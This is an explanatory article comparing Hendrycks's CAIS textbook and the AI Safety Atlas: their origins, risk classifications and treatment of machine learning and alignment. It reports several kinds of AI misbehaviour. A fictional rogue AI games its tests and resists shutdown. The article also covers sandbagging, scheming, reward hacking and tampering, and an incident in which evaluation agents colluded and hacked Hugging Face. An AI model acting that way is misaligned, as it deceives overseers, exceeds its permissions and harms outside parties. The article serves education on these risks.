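# Free online textbooks that introduce AI safety to general learners

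## The two textbooks and why they were written

*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), by Dan Hendrycks, and the *AI Safety Atlas* (2024), by Markov Grey, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and colleagues, are free textbooks on AI safety. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in the United States. Grey and Segerie wrote theirs at the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) in Paris. Both books are several hundred pages of connected prose, and anyone can read them online without enrolling in a course. Grey's team calls Hendrycks's book the CAIS textbook.

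AI safety is the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, whether the cause is the system, its users or its surroundings. Alignment, one part of AI safety, means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Misuse, which Hendrycks calls "malicious use", is harm that people deliberately cause with AI, as when a criminal group uses an AI system to help plan a cyberattack. Systemic risk is harm that arises from how AI interacts with institutions, markets and other systems, rather than from a single faulty model or malicious user. Governance is the company rules, laws and international agreements that steer how people develop and use AI. Not all writers in the field use these terms this way. In its 2022 post *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*, the Center for AI Safety acknowledged that definitions of alignment vary and defined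 it as reducing the hazards that come from models pursuing the wrong goals.

### What newcomers read before

Before these books, people who wanted to learn about AI safety usually got a list of links. The best-known list was the syllabus of AI Safety Fundamentals (AISF), a course that grew out of a curriculum by the researcher Richard Ngo. The training organisation BlueDot Impact runs the course for small groups. When the Atlas team first applied for money on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, it wrote that most other AI safety courses used the AISF syllabus as their core.

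The team objected that such a syllabus is a patchwork of blog posts and research papers that vary in technical depth and style. Few of the readings are self-contained. A post written for people already in the field assumes background knowledge, so a student can spend an evening following links to earlier posts, and the links in those, to understand one concept. The vocabulary also varies. A student might meet "specification gaming", "reward misspecification", "reward hacking" and "proxy gaming" in four different readings. All four concern systems that do well on the measure they are given and badly on what people wanted from them, but a student with only a list of links has no guide to whether the terms mean the same thing.

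Grey had been a participant or facilitator in five AISF groups. He recalled that half the participants tended to drop out by the fourth week, and that often only two or three of the original ten or twelve still came regularly at the end. People leave free courses for many reasons, but the complaint he heard most often was that the readings took far longer than the advertised times.

The Atlas team was asking for money to write a replacement, so it had a strong incentive to exaggerate the lists' flaws. But Center for AI Safety staff had made much the same point in 2022, writing that researchers would struggle to understand existing work if someone simply handed them posts and papers. They also called Ngo's course the best available conceptual overview, but objected to what it left out.

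### The CAIS textbook

Hendrycks first tried to fill the gap with a course, Introduction to ML Safety, which he had been working on for eight months when CAIS announced it. The course required a background in machine learning (ML), in which programs learn from data. Students wrote essays and code. In one programming assignment, they implemented methods for adversarial robustness, which means keeping a model reliable on inputs designed to fool it. Another dealt with Trojans, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model and a particular input triggers. CAIS left out research areas that did not yet have an experimental ML component. It thought most existing materials were written as if readers were already sympathetic to the idea that AI might threaten human survival, and it wanted to reach ML researchers who were not.

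Much of that course remains in the textbook. Its sections on monitoring, robustness, alignment and systemic safety reappear, under the same names, as sections of a single chapter called "Single-Agent Safety". Its lectures on risk decomposition, accident models and "black swans" (extreme events without precedent) are now sections of the chapter on safety engineering, the established discipline of designing hazardous systems such as aircraft and reactors so that failures are rare and contained. The rest of the textbook is mostly new. A long chapter explains machine learning from the beginning, whereas the course had a review lecture. Ethics, game theory and governance take up more than two-fifths of the chapter pages, whereas the course had one lecture on machine ethics and one on cooperation between AI systems.

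Taylor & Francis, which owns the imprint CRC Press, lists the chapters of *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* with these lengths:

| Part | Chapter | Main matter | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and Societal-Scale Risks | 1. Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks | Malicious use, AI races, organisational failures, rogue AIs | 48 |
| | 2. Artificial Intelligence Fundamentals | Machine learning, deep learning, scaling laws | 64 |
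| Safety | 3. Single-Agent Safety | Monitoring, robustness, alignment | 61 |
| | 4. Safety Engineering | Risk equations, safe design, accident models, rare events | 62 |
| | 5. Complex Systems | Why systems with many interacting parts resist prediction and control | 41 |
| Ethics and Society | 6. Beneficial AI and Machine Ethics | Law, fairness, markets, wellbeing, moral uncertainty | 79 |
| | 7. Collective Action Problems | Game theory, cooperation, conflict, evolutionary pressures | 84 |
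| | 8. Governance | Companies, states, treaties, control of computing power | 49 |

The Center for AI Safety put *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* online in 2024 and announced it, together with a free course, in *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. Hendrycks uploaded a 603-page version to the preprint server arXiv on 1 November 2024. CRC Press published a 544-page hardcover on 31 December, with 2025 as the copyright year. OAPEN, a library of open-access academic books, has a 562-page file. Because page counts differ between editions, a page reference is of little use unless it names the edition. Spotify has an audiobook, and the book's website adds videos, slides, quizzes and seven appendices on subjects such as normative ethics and reinforcement learning.

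The open-access edition is published under a Creative Commons licence (CC BY-NC-ND 4.0). Anyone may copy and share the text if they credit Hendrycks and do not use it commercially, but they may not distribute altered versions. A teacher can hand out a whole chapter, for example, but would need permission to circulate a rewritten or translated one. The licence does not cover third-party material, such as borrowed figures, unless the credit line says otherwise.

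In his introduction, Hendrycks gives three goals: to consolidate fragmented knowledge on AI risk, to make its core ideas more precise, and to lower the barriers for beginners. He argues that most people reason about AI risk with conceptual models they have never spelled out, and that these models shape their conclusions. He wants to replace them with "explicit, time-tested models" from engineering, economics, biology, philosophy and other disciplines, which no single text had yet brought together. These models apply to people, companies, states and AI systems alike, so readers can use them to think about risks that nobody has described yet. That makes them a sensible choice for a printed book about a technology that changes quickly.

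The frameworks are "time-tested" only in their home disciplines, and a method that works for chemical plants may not carry over to software that learns. CAIS acknowledged in 2022 that it was unclear how far AI safety resembles the safety of cars or planes. But it argued that the general lessons had held up across many industries, including some that face intelligent adversaries, such as information security and defence.

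Hendrycks says he gives little room to misinformation, privacy breaches, environmental damage and several other present harms because he thinks other authors already treat them well. He concentrates on new, large-scale and sometimes irreversible threats from advanced systems. He says readers need not have studied AI or philosophy and can skip the few formulas without losing the main points. The publisher recommends the book to upper-level undergraduates and postgraduates. Both descriptions can be true, but a newcomer with no university training should probably take the publisher's recommendation into account.

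### The Atlas

The Atlas combines Segerie's teaching with Grey's reading summaries. Since 2022 Segerie has taught the Turing Seminar, an accredited course on AI safety at two elite French institutions, ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay, with a syllabus loosely based on the AISF list of links. In the same year he founded ML4Good, a series of ten-day bootcamps in technical AI safety. Grey wrote one-page summaries of every reading in the AISF syllabus during his first course, and other groups began sharing the document. The authors had worked on the textbook for seven or eight months without funding when they first applied on Manifund. CeSIA was not founded until March 2024.

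Grey is the primary author. Segerie, CeSIA's executive director, oversees the scientific direction. The other named authors are Jeanne Salle, who has taught the seminar at ENS Ulm, and Charles Martinet, CeSIA's head of policy. Vincent Corruble, a professor at Sorbonne University, and Fabien Roger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, advise them.

Accounts of who funded the book differ slightly. Grey and colleagues credit Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, on the book's overview page, while CeSIA has named Ryan Kidd as the main funder. Kidd gave his money as a "regrant", from a budget that Manifund lets chosen individuals hand out at their discretion. In its 2025 application on Manifund, the team lists both sources for the first six months, when the project had one full-time worker.

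The book has nine chapters. "Capabilities" explains why AI systems keep becoming more able and more general, "Risks" covers what could go wrong as they do, and "Strategies" covers what might be done about it. "Governance" is fourth, followed by the technical half of the book. "Evaluations" covers how to test what a system can do and tends to do. "Specification" explains why it is difficult to tell a system what we want, and "Generalization" explains why a system may learn a different goal from the one its training was meant to teach. "Scalable Oversight" is about how people can supervise systems whose work they can no longer check directly, and "Interpretability" is about attempts to find out what happens inside a model. An early plan included a tenth chapter on agent foundations, which is mathematical research into what it is to be an agent, but the published book omits it.

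The Atlas emphasizes different topics from the CAIS textbook. In 2025, the Atlas team pointed out that evaluations, monitoring and interpretability share one subsection in the CAIS textbook and get whole chapters in the Atlas. That is about right, since Hendrycks's section on monitoring covers all three in some 17 pages. The team also claimed that he squeezes robustness and alignment into one subsection, which is a little unfair because each has its own section and together they fill about 34 pages. The two teams also wrote for different readers. The Atlas team designed the introductory and governance chapters for anyone, but the core for students who want technical depth and may go on to do research.

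On the home page of CeSIA's *AI Safety ATLAS*, the team describes the text as open-source and says researchers and educators around the world improve it. Edits to the source automatically update the website and a typeset version. Grey and Segerie have also released material from the book as stand-alone papers, including *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which covers the risks in more than ninety pages.

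CAIS also campaigns on AI policy. On 18 November 2026 it published a statement titled "MisAnthropic" and, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, accused Anthropic of retreating from its safety commitments and trying to weaken AI bills in California and New York. CeSIA also campaigns on AI policy, including for binding international agreements. Segerie lists himself as the initiator of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which is part of that effort.

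### The argument from research debt

The Atlas team took its case for writing a textbook from an essay about research in general, *Research Debt* (2017), by Chris Olah and Shan Carter. The essay turns on "interpretive labor", the energy that goes into getting an idea from one mind into another. An author can spend a lot of it on a good explanation, or spend little and leave the readers to struggle. Suppose the author spends *a*, and each of *N* readers then spends *b* on understanding the result. The total cost is

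*a* + *bN*

An author writes an explanation once, but every reader has to work through it, so extra work on the explanation is worthwhile whenever the effort it saves each reader, multiplied by the number of readers, exceeds that extra work. Olah's average blog post had over 100,000 readers, and he estimated that saving each of them one second would save humanity about 30 hours.

Everyone in a research field both writes and reads, so as the field grows, each member has more colleagues to understand. Past some size this takes too much effort, so people specialise and the field fragments. Olah and Carter call the accumulated shortage of good explanations research debt. They think it persists because hardly anyone gets a career, or even credit, for explaining other people's ideas.

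Newcomers to AI safety each spend hours piecing together the same concepts from the same scattered posts. Grey's team argued that a clear text that saves each reader one hour would give the field hundreds more hours for useful work, and would also let policymakers follow the technical discussion.

The arithmetic holds up in a rough check against the team's own figures. The team estimated that upgrading one section of the Atlas would take at least 20 hours, and each chapter has three to five sections, so nine chapters would take at least 540 to 900 hours. To save as much time as it took, the upgrade would have to save each of the 400 or so students the team counted at the time about 1.35 to 2.25 hours. That seems achievable for a text of over 600 pages.

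But the hour saved is an assumption, and the team offered no measurement of it. The team collected ratings of each chapter and asked students how well they felt they had understood. Estimating the saving would require giving one group the Atlas and another the links, then comparing how long each took to reach the same level on a test. The argument also depends on readers spending the hours they save on AI safety, which is plausible for a student who wants to become a researcher but much less so for a casual reader.

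Olah and Carter wrote that "we can't solve research debt by having one person write a textbook," because that person's energy would be spread too thin to polish every idea from scratch. The Atlas team, which has one full-time worker, ran into this problem when it found it increasingly hard to keep up with new research. It started to use AI tools that go through hundreds of papers, posts and transcripts at once. By the time of the 2025 application, it had used them for the chapter on evaluations and parts of the chapter on risks.

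## How each book classifies the risks

Hendrycks's textbook and Grey and Segerie's Atlas both sort the risks of AI before explaining any of them in depth. Hendrycks's textbook sorts them by cause: malicious intent, surroundings that push people into danger, accidents in organisations, and problems within the AI system itself. The Atlas sorts them by who is responsible. The two methods classify a terrorist's use of a chatbot to plan an attack the same way, but they differ on a company that neglects safety because its rivals do.

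### Four sources of catastrophe

In his first chapter, Hendrycks names four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, the AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. For each, he tells at least one fictional story, about a page long, that starts small and ends in disaster.

Malicious use is the intentional source of risk. Hendrycks illustrates it with a story in which a biotechnology startup gives approved researchers a model that designs cures, and somebody leaks it within weeks. An extremist group that has failed for years to engineer a deadly virus uses the model to design one, which spreads for months before anyone detects it. He keeps the details vague to avoid inspiring imitators. The category also includes misuse by governments and companies, such as a regime that uses AI surveillance and censorship to make its rule permanent.

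The AI race covers competition between states and between companies. In *Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024), the chapter's summary on the book's website, Hendrycks describes it as competition that compels people to deploy unsafe AI systems or cede control to them. In one of his two stories, about automated warfare, military leaders let AI systems retaliate on their own because a new weapon leaves too little time for people to decide. The leaders would prefer that every country automate less, but they do not trust their adversaries to hold back. Then one system mistakenly detects an attack and strikes, the other side's systems strike back, and the war is over before anyone works out how it started. Hendrycks thinks a failure to stop AI races would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe, one from which humanity could never recover.

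Organisational risks are accidents. The story is about a company that has hired a chief risk officer only to comply with regulation. The officer warns that the next model could help people hack into critical systems, but the other executives are unconcerned, and one points out that competitors do much less. After the model is released, an inexperienced hacker uses it to get further into a large bank's network than anyone before him. The company blocks that one kind of help and carries on. The officer objects again, is overruled and resigns, but a non-disparagement agreement prevents the officer from telling the public why. Terrorists then use the company's next model to steal nuclear and biological secrets.

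Rogue AIs are systems that pursue goals against human interests. In Hendrycks's example, a company tests a new system carefully and retrains it until it passes every test. However, the system has learned only to behave well under testing, and has acquired a goal of preserving itself. It stays helpful until so many people rely on it that shutting it down would be extremely disruptive, then starts to secure its own hardware. Hendrycks calls the mechanisms behind this class of risk more speculative than those behind the others.

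Hendrycks sorts these stories by the cause he wants people to act on, so a student who sorts them by what finally goes wrong will misplace most of them. Terrorists do the damage in the story about an organisation, a malfunction starts the war in the story about a race, and the story about malicious use depends on a leak. He ends the chapter with examples of how the causes contribute to one another. For instance, a race may lead a company to spend less on information security, so that a model leaks and someone malicious gets hold of it.

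### Three categories and seven amplifiers

*Risks* (Grey and Segerie, 2024), the second chapter of the Atlas, divides risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. CeSIA's *Risk Decomposition* defines these categories. In misuse, the people using the AI system are responsible, and the system is just a tool. In misalignment, the harm comes from AI behaviour that no human intended, including that of several AI systems interacting or cooperating. With systemic risks, so many parties share responsibility that the harm is hard to trace to any of them, and harm can occur even if every AI system is aligned and everyone uses it responsibly.

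The team rates severity separately from cause. A cyberattack that disables one country's power grid is destructive but local. A catastrophic risk threatens the survival of roughly 10 per cent or more of the world's population, about the share the Black Death may have killed. An existential risk threatens to leave humanity permanently unable to recover its potential. Any cause can go with any severity, so a student can ask, for example, how a systemic failure might become existential. Hendrycks has less need for this scale because he limits his chapter to catastrophes.

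CeSIA's *Risk Amplifiers* adds seven factors that make the risks worse:

- **Accidents.** Small errors can have large effects. In 1962 NASA had to destroy the Mariner 1 spacecraft about 290 seconds after launch because a programmer had left out a hyphen.
- **Indifference.** A company may know that its product does harm and release it anyway, as Massachusetts alleged in a lawsuit about Instagram and teenagers.
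- **Unpredictability.** In 2021, forecasters with excellent records expected the best score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, to rise from 44 to 57 per cent by June 2022. It reached 68 per cent.
- **Black boxes.** Developers train models instead of assembling them from tested parts, and they understand little of what the models have learned.
- **Deployment scale.** Some systems already have enormous audiences, including a Chinese companion chatbot with 600 million users.
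- **Race dynamics.** Safety work is costly, so each competitor skimps on it to move faster.
- **Coordination challenges.** Parties that would gain from a deal may still fail to reach one, since negotiators have reasons to lie and may be unable to bind themselves to their promises.

The list mixes different kinds of things. Black boxes are a property of the technology, indifference is a fault in people, and an accident is usually the harm itself rather than something that makes another harm worse. A student can still use the list to ask which factors apply to any scenario.

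### Where the schemes part

The two books share many examples but classify them differently. Both describe how OpenAI researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward while training a language model. The training then favoured the worst output, and the model produced more and more sexually explicit text while the researchers slept. Hendrycks puts this under organisational risks, and CeSIA puts it under accidents, which it classes as an amplifier of other risks. Both also include Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly dismissed a computer's warning of incoming American missiles. Hendrycks uses him to illustrate the AI race, while CeSIA's *Misuse Risks* discusses him alongside autonomous weapons and the military arms race. The Atlas therefore covers racing both as an amplifier of all risks and as part of misuse.

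Hendrycks's best case for treating the race as its own source of risk is his other race story, about an autonomous economy. Companies hand more and more work to AI systems because their competitors do. The systems do the work better and more cheaply than people, who gradually lose the skills to run their own affairs. For most of the story, nobody acts maliciously and nothing obviously malfunctions. A student who has learned only that competition amplifies other risks might look for one here and not find it. The story does fit among the Atlas's systemic risks, but the student has to see that competition can be the whole problem.

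Hendrycks's classification makes racing look like one danger among four, when it also makes the other three worse. His remedies for racing, which the Center for AI Safety lists on its web page *AI Risk*, include safety regulations, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI systems. All of these would also help against accidents and malicious use. He also has no separate class for harms that arise from the surroundings without a race. For example, he worries that people might hand over so much thinking to AI that they become helpless. He puts this worry in his section on the corporate race, but "systemic risk" is a better name for it because he expects people to do this partly "out of convenience", which doesn't depend on competition.

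Hendrycks uses history to justify a separate class of organisational risks, arguing that disasters happen even without competition. The space race had largely faded by the time the Challenger shuttle exploded in 1986, and Chernobyl was a state-run plant without international competitors. He puts accidents he blames on competition under the AI race instead, such as the two crashes of a hastily updated Boeing airliner that killed 346 people. The classes overlap, because he also says that NASA put the pace of launches ahead of safety, and a launch schedule is a kind of pressure too. But a student who learns the distinction will at least ask who inside the organisation could have stopped the accident, and why they did not.

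A student of the Atlas may not get that far with the reversed reward. It was not misuse, because no one wanted the result, and it was hardly systemic, because one small group of researchers was responsible. That leaves misalignment, which the Atlas attributes to problems in the machine learning process or other technical difficulties. This description is accurate, but it leaves out that nobody was watching the training run. The Atlas does discuss such failings as amplifiers of risk, and its next chapter recommends a better safety culture. But it lists safety culture as a remedy for systemic risks, so the student finds the remedy under a different heading from the problem.

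### One incident in both schemes

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was evaluating their hacking ability. An AI agent is a system that acts on its own to pursue a goal. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* of 1 September covered two technical reports about the incident.

According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated the agents' conduct in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and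 about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

Neither book covers the incident, which happened after both came out, but their definitions are clear enough to apply:

| Contributing cause | CAIS textbook | Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Agents attacked an outside company, apparently to learn about the scorer | Rogue AIs | Misalignment |
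| Hundreds of agents cooperated | Rogue AIs | Misalignment |
| OpenAI's measures to isolate the agents failed | Organisational risks | No category of its own; accidents as an amplifier |
| OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to trace it to its agents | Organisational risks | No category of its own; black boxes as a possible amplifier |
| Competition between AI companies, if it made OpenAI less careful | AI race | Race dynamics as an amplifier |

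The agents' attack was neither malicious use nor misuse, because no human intended it. A student who went by the books' headings could get this wrong, since the Atlas discusses cyberattacks under misuse and Hendrycks under the AI race, so the definitions have to take priority over the headings. The Atlas is slightly more helpful on cooperation between agents because its definition of misalignment explicitly includes it, though Hendrycks also considers groups of AI systems that go rogue.

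The CAIS textbook is more useful than the Atlas on OpenAI's part in the incident, because the Atlas lets a student call the incident misalignment and look no further. Among organisational risks, Hendrycks discusses research that deliberately brings out dangerous abilities in an AI system to study them. He compares it to experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and thinks it may be prudent only under strict safety procedures. An evaluation of hacking ability carries a similar danger. He also argues that organisations should assume accidents will happen and concentrate on keeping them from growing into catastrophes. A student applying that advice would ask why one failure of isolation was enough to let hundreds of agents reach another company.

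The last row of the table is conditional because the facts above do not show that OpenAI was less careful because of its rivals. Showing this would take evidence of a particular decision, such as managers dropping a safeguard to meet a deadline. Students of either book should be wary of citing competition as a cause just because the scheme has a category for it.

Misalignment seems a better label for the attack than systemic risk, because OpenAI ran the agents and responsibility for them was not spread across many parties. That label does not cover the failure to contain the attack. One could also argue for systemic risk, since a test at one company ended in a break-in at another. CeSIA admits that some cases do not fit neatly, such as an advanced system that does harm through both misaligned objectives and its integration with global systems.

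### The classes and the later chapters

The CAIS textbook does not organise its remaining chapters by these four classes. In his introduction, Hendrycks matches malicious use with the chapter on governance, the AI race with collective action problems, organisational risks with safety engineering, and rogue AIs with single-agent safety. He calls the match loose and imperfect because many of the risks and frameworks apply to more than one class.

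A reader worried about only one of the four sources of risk would miss relevant material by reading only the matching chapter of Hendrycks's book. At the end of his first chapter, Hendrycks links organisational risks to both the safety engineering chapter and the complex systems chapter. He does not tie the machine ethics chapter to any one source, because the values built into AI systems can worsen or reduce many of the risks. The governance chapter covers corporate governance, which a reader might expect to find with organisational risks. The single-agent safety chapter, which is meant to cover rogue AIs, has a section on people who use AI systems to gain power, which is malicious use.

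Grey and colleagues use their categories for longer. They sort the remedies in the "Strategies" chapter into the same three groups as the risks, so that a student who has just read about misuse can look up what might prevent it. After that chapter, they too organise the material differently.

### A catalogue that draws on the Atlas

The Atlas has also been used outside teaching. *AI safety solutions mapping*, an article on OECD.AI, the AI policy website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, describes a catalogue that matches AI risks with methods for reducing them. The catalogue belongs to GRASP (Global Risk and AI Safety Preparedness), a project at the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government in Dubai. For malicious use, it includes red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. For loss of control, it includes monitoring for unusual behaviour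 and ways to isolate a system that shows it. The project also links the risks and methods to regulations such as the EU AI Act, so policymakers can look up what might satisfy a given rule.

The article, written before the project presented the catalogue in Paris in February 2025, credits both the Atlas and the MIT AI Risk Repository as foundations. But the catalogue's eight risk areas look much more like the repository's. *The AI Risk Repository* (2024) has seven domains, and six of them reappear in the catalogue under the same or similar names: discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, socioeconomic and environmental harm, and system failures. The seventh, human-computer interaction, has no area of its own. The catalogue adds race dynamics and loss of control, which is close to what the Atlas team calls misalignment. The Atlas team treats race dynamics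 as an amplifier, whereas the catalogue lists them as a separate risk area, much as Hendrycks does.

The catalogue is only modest evidence of the Atlas's influence, because the people who drew on the Atlas included its own publisher, CeSIA, which supervised the technical work and created the project's classification of risks and solutions. The article also includes a disclaimer that its authors' opinions do not necessarily reflect the official views of the OECD.

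## How AI works and the alignment problem, as each book teaches them

Hendrycks and the Atlas team both explain how AI works before they explain how a system can end up with the wrong goals. Hendrycks starts with the general idea of a program that learns from data and works up to the systems behind today's chatbots, while the Atlas team starts with those systems and spends little time on anything older.

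### Machine learning for beginners

Hendrycks calls his chapter on AI non-mathematical, and it mostly is. He gives a history that runs from Talos, the bronze giant of Greek myth, to ChatGPT, then explains the basics of machine learning in terms that a reader who has never programmed can follow. He suggests describing any machine learning system by its task, its inputs, its outputs and the way it learns. A model that prices houses, for example, takes in features such as floor area and number of bedrooms and predicts a price. Its parameters are adjustable numbers, such as the weight it puts on floor area, and training changes them to shrink the gap between the predicted prices and the real ones.

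The formulas come when he explains how to judge a model, and they are only fractions. Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct, but Hendrycks warns that it can mislead. If 95 per cent of emails are not spam, a filter that lets everything through is 95 per cent accurate. He therefore adds two measures:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

For a spam filter, true positives (TP) are the spam emails it catches, false positives (FP) are the good emails it flags, and false negatives (FN) are the spam emails it misses. Suppose 50 of 1,000 emails are spam. A filter that flags nothing has 95 per cent accuracy and zero recall. Another filter flags 60 emails, 40 of them spam. Its precision is 40/60, or 67 per cent, and its recall is 40/50, or 80 per cent, but its accuracy is 97 per cent, only two points higher than the first filter's. The example prepares readers well for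 the alignment problem because it shows that a filter can score highly without catching any spam.

Hendrycks makes some small errors. He writes that raising a model's precision necessarily lowers its recall, when it only tends to. He also dates the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, to 2018. Grey and Segerie give the correct year, 2017.

Hendrycks spends about five pages on scaling laws, which are equations that relate a model's performance to its number of parameters and the amount of data it learns from. Many are power laws, in which one quantity varies with a power of another, as the area of a square does with the length of its side. If a model's error were proportional to *N*^(−0.1), for example, where *N* is the number of parameters and the exponent is invented, doubling *N* would cut the error by about 7 per cent. Halving the error would take 2^10, or about a thousand,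 times as many parameters. So a company can predict how much a larger model will improve, but each further improvement costs much more than the last.

*Capabilities* (Grey and Segerie, 2024) also covers scaling. It introduces the "bitter lesson", the observation that simple methods with enormous computing power often beat clever hand-designed ones, and then the debate over whether scale alone is enough. Much of the chapter is about forecasting, including "biological anchors", a method that estimates how much computing power advanced AI will need by comparing it with living things. Grey and Segerie estimate that the chapter takes 94 minutes to read, plus 51 for the optional appendices.

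The Atlas is clearest on general-purpose systems. CeSIA's *Foundation Models* explains, without formulas, the two stages of training a large model. In pre-training, developers hide part of the data, such as the bottom half of a picture or the next word after "The cat sat on the", and have the model predict it. The hidden part is the answer, so nobody has to label the data, and the model can learn from vast amounts of text and images. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further for a particular purpose. CeSIA compares this to building a bank, a restaurant or a house on the same foundation.

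The comparison also shows why a fault in the foundation is dangerous. The fault can pass into every product that developers build on it, so many systems might fail in the same way at once. Because pre-training does not target a particular task, developers also have only limited control over what the model learns. Hendrycks's house-price example does not prepare readers for this lack of control, because its developers decide in advance exactly what the model will predict.

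CeSIA is less careful about emergence, the appearance in large models of abilities that smaller ones lacked. It says these abilities often appear suddenly, but some of the suddenness can come from how they are tested. If a problem has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*^5. That is 3 per cent when *p* is 0.5, 33 per cent when *p* is 0.8 and 77 per cent when *p* is 0.95. A test that gives no credit for nearly correct answers can therefore show a sudden jump in scores when the model has improved steadily.

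Both books discourage readers from asking just whether a system is "AGI", or artificial general intelligence. Hendrycks separates skill from generality: a chess program is highly skilled but not general, while a chatbot may have some generality and play chess badly. He prefers to ask when a particular dangerous ability will arrive. Grey and Segerie also prefer continuous scales. *AI Safety 101*, an earlier version of their chapter on the forum LessWrong, introduced the term (*t*, *n*)-AGI for a system that outperforms *n* human experts who have time *t* for a task. Readers can follow the notation without doing any calculation.

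Hendrycks's textbook is probably the better starting point for a complete beginner. For example, it explains that GPUs are chips that were built to draw video games and that researchers found useful for training models, whereas CeSIA's Atlas mentions transformers and GPUs only in passing. Someone who knows roughly what machine learning is and wants to know why large models worry people will learn that faster from the Atlas.

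### One technical chapter or five

Hendrycks covers opaqueness, robustness and alignment in one chapter, on single-agent safety. In a talk, *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, he explained alignment as making the model itself less hazardous, so that it stays safe even if other controls fail. Robustness reduces risk by making a system harder to fool, and monitoring does so by spotting trouble early. In the textbook, he begins each topic with faults that exist now and moves to an extreme version, which he calls a tail risk. For deception, for example, this is a "treacherous turn", as in his story of the system that passed every test.

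About ten pages of the chapter are on power, which Hendrycks first discusses in his opening chapter. His argument there has three premises, which he calls plausible but not certain. The first is that people will have strong incentives to build powerful AI agents. The second is that perfectly controlled agents are probably harder to build than imperfectly controlled ones, which may still look good enough to deploy. The third is that some of the imperfectly controlled agents will deliberately seek power over humans.

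Most disagreement is likely to be about the last premise. Hendrycks supports it with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a robot that has to fetch coffee. The robot cannot do so if it no longer exists, so even this trivial goal gives it a reason to preserve itself. His experimental evidence is weaker. OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek, and the hiders learned to build shelters out of nearby objects even though they were rewarded only for staying hidden. This shows that agents can learn useful means to an end without being directly rewarded for them, but building a shelter in a game is very different from seeking power over people.

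The Atlas has five chapters on the technical problems. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), the stand-alone version of its chapter on evaluations, distinguishes between what a model can do when pushed to its limits, what it tends to do by default, and whether safeguards hold when it tries to get around them. Grey and Segerie warn that a test can prove that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one, partly because a model may deliberately do badly on the test, which is called "sandbagging".

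"Specification" explains how rewards go wrong, and then how developers might avoid writing them by hand, by having the system either imitate people or learn from their feedback.

"Generalization", as Grey and colleagues summarise it, covers goal misgeneralization, in which a system's abilities carry over to new situations but the intended goal does not. For example, a robot trained to fetch a cup that is always on a red table may learn to go to red tables instead. If someone moves the cup, the robot will go skilfully to the wrong place. The reward is correct throughout, so rewriting it would not help. Grey and colleagues then explain how a capable system with the wrong goal might hide that goal, which they call deceptive alignment or scheming.

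One method in "Scalable Oversight" is debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. The hope is that the judge can recognise a flaw more easily than find one. Other methods break a task into parts small enough to check, or use a weaker model to supervise a stronger one.

"Interpretability" covers methods that only observe a model, such as probing, which tests whether a researcher can read a given piece of information from the model's internal activity. It also covers methods that interfere with the model. In activation patching, for example, a researcher copies internal activity from one run into another to see whether the answer changes.

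Hendrycks covers many of these subjects too, but sometimes differently. For instance, his opening chapter has a section on goal drift, which resembles goal misgeneralization but happens later. A system that keeps learning after its release may come to value something for its own sake, such as power, because it has often accompanied success. Thorough testing before release could catch a goal the system misgeneralized in training, but not one it acquires later.

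On Manifund, the Atlas team claimed that its textbook has much greater technical depth than the CAIS textbook. This is plainly true for evaluations. Grey and Segerie's chapter on them has about 75 pages, more than Hendrycks's entire chapter on single-agent safety. Hendrycks's subsection on evaluations and anomaly detection is about a page long, though he adds several more pages on systems that game their evaluations. The difference is smaller elsewhere. Grey and Segerie (2023) put the reading time of *Specification* at 59 minutes. Assuming 450 words a page and a reading speed of 240 words a minute, Hendrycks's seven pages on proxy gaming take about 13 minutes, and his entire single-agent chapter takes just under two hours.

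Length is only a rough guide to depth, and the five chapters are uneven. The team told donors in 2025 that the chapter on generalization drew mainly on a few papers from Google DeepMind and MIRI, a research institute in Berkeley, and needed more experimental evidence. Hendrycks also covers some topics in more detail. He spends four pages on adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool a model, which Grey and colleagues do not mention in their summary of the Atlas.

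### Proxy gaming and specification gaming

The books differ most usefully on a failure that both consider basic: a high score that means little, like the spam filter's.

Developers often cannot measure what they want, so they give the system a measurable proxy that seems to correlate with it. The system then exploits the difference between the two, which Hendrycks calls proxy gaming. In his talk, he treated proxy gaming as another name for what other speakers had called reward hacking.

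CeSIA's *Specification Gaming* uses more terms. Specification gaming is the general failure, in which a system meets the stated objective in an unintended way. Reward hacking is specification gaming by a system that learns from rewards. Reward misspecification is a fault in the reward itself, and reward tampering occurs when the system interferes with the process that produces the reward. One box muddles these definitions by describing misspecification as the issue of providing an accurate reward, which is the developers' task rather than their failure. The distinctions are still worth learning. CeSIA points out that a system can hack even a well-specified reward if the software that implements it has a bug. The developers should then fix the bug rather than change the reward, but a student who knows only the term "proxy gaming" might not think of that.

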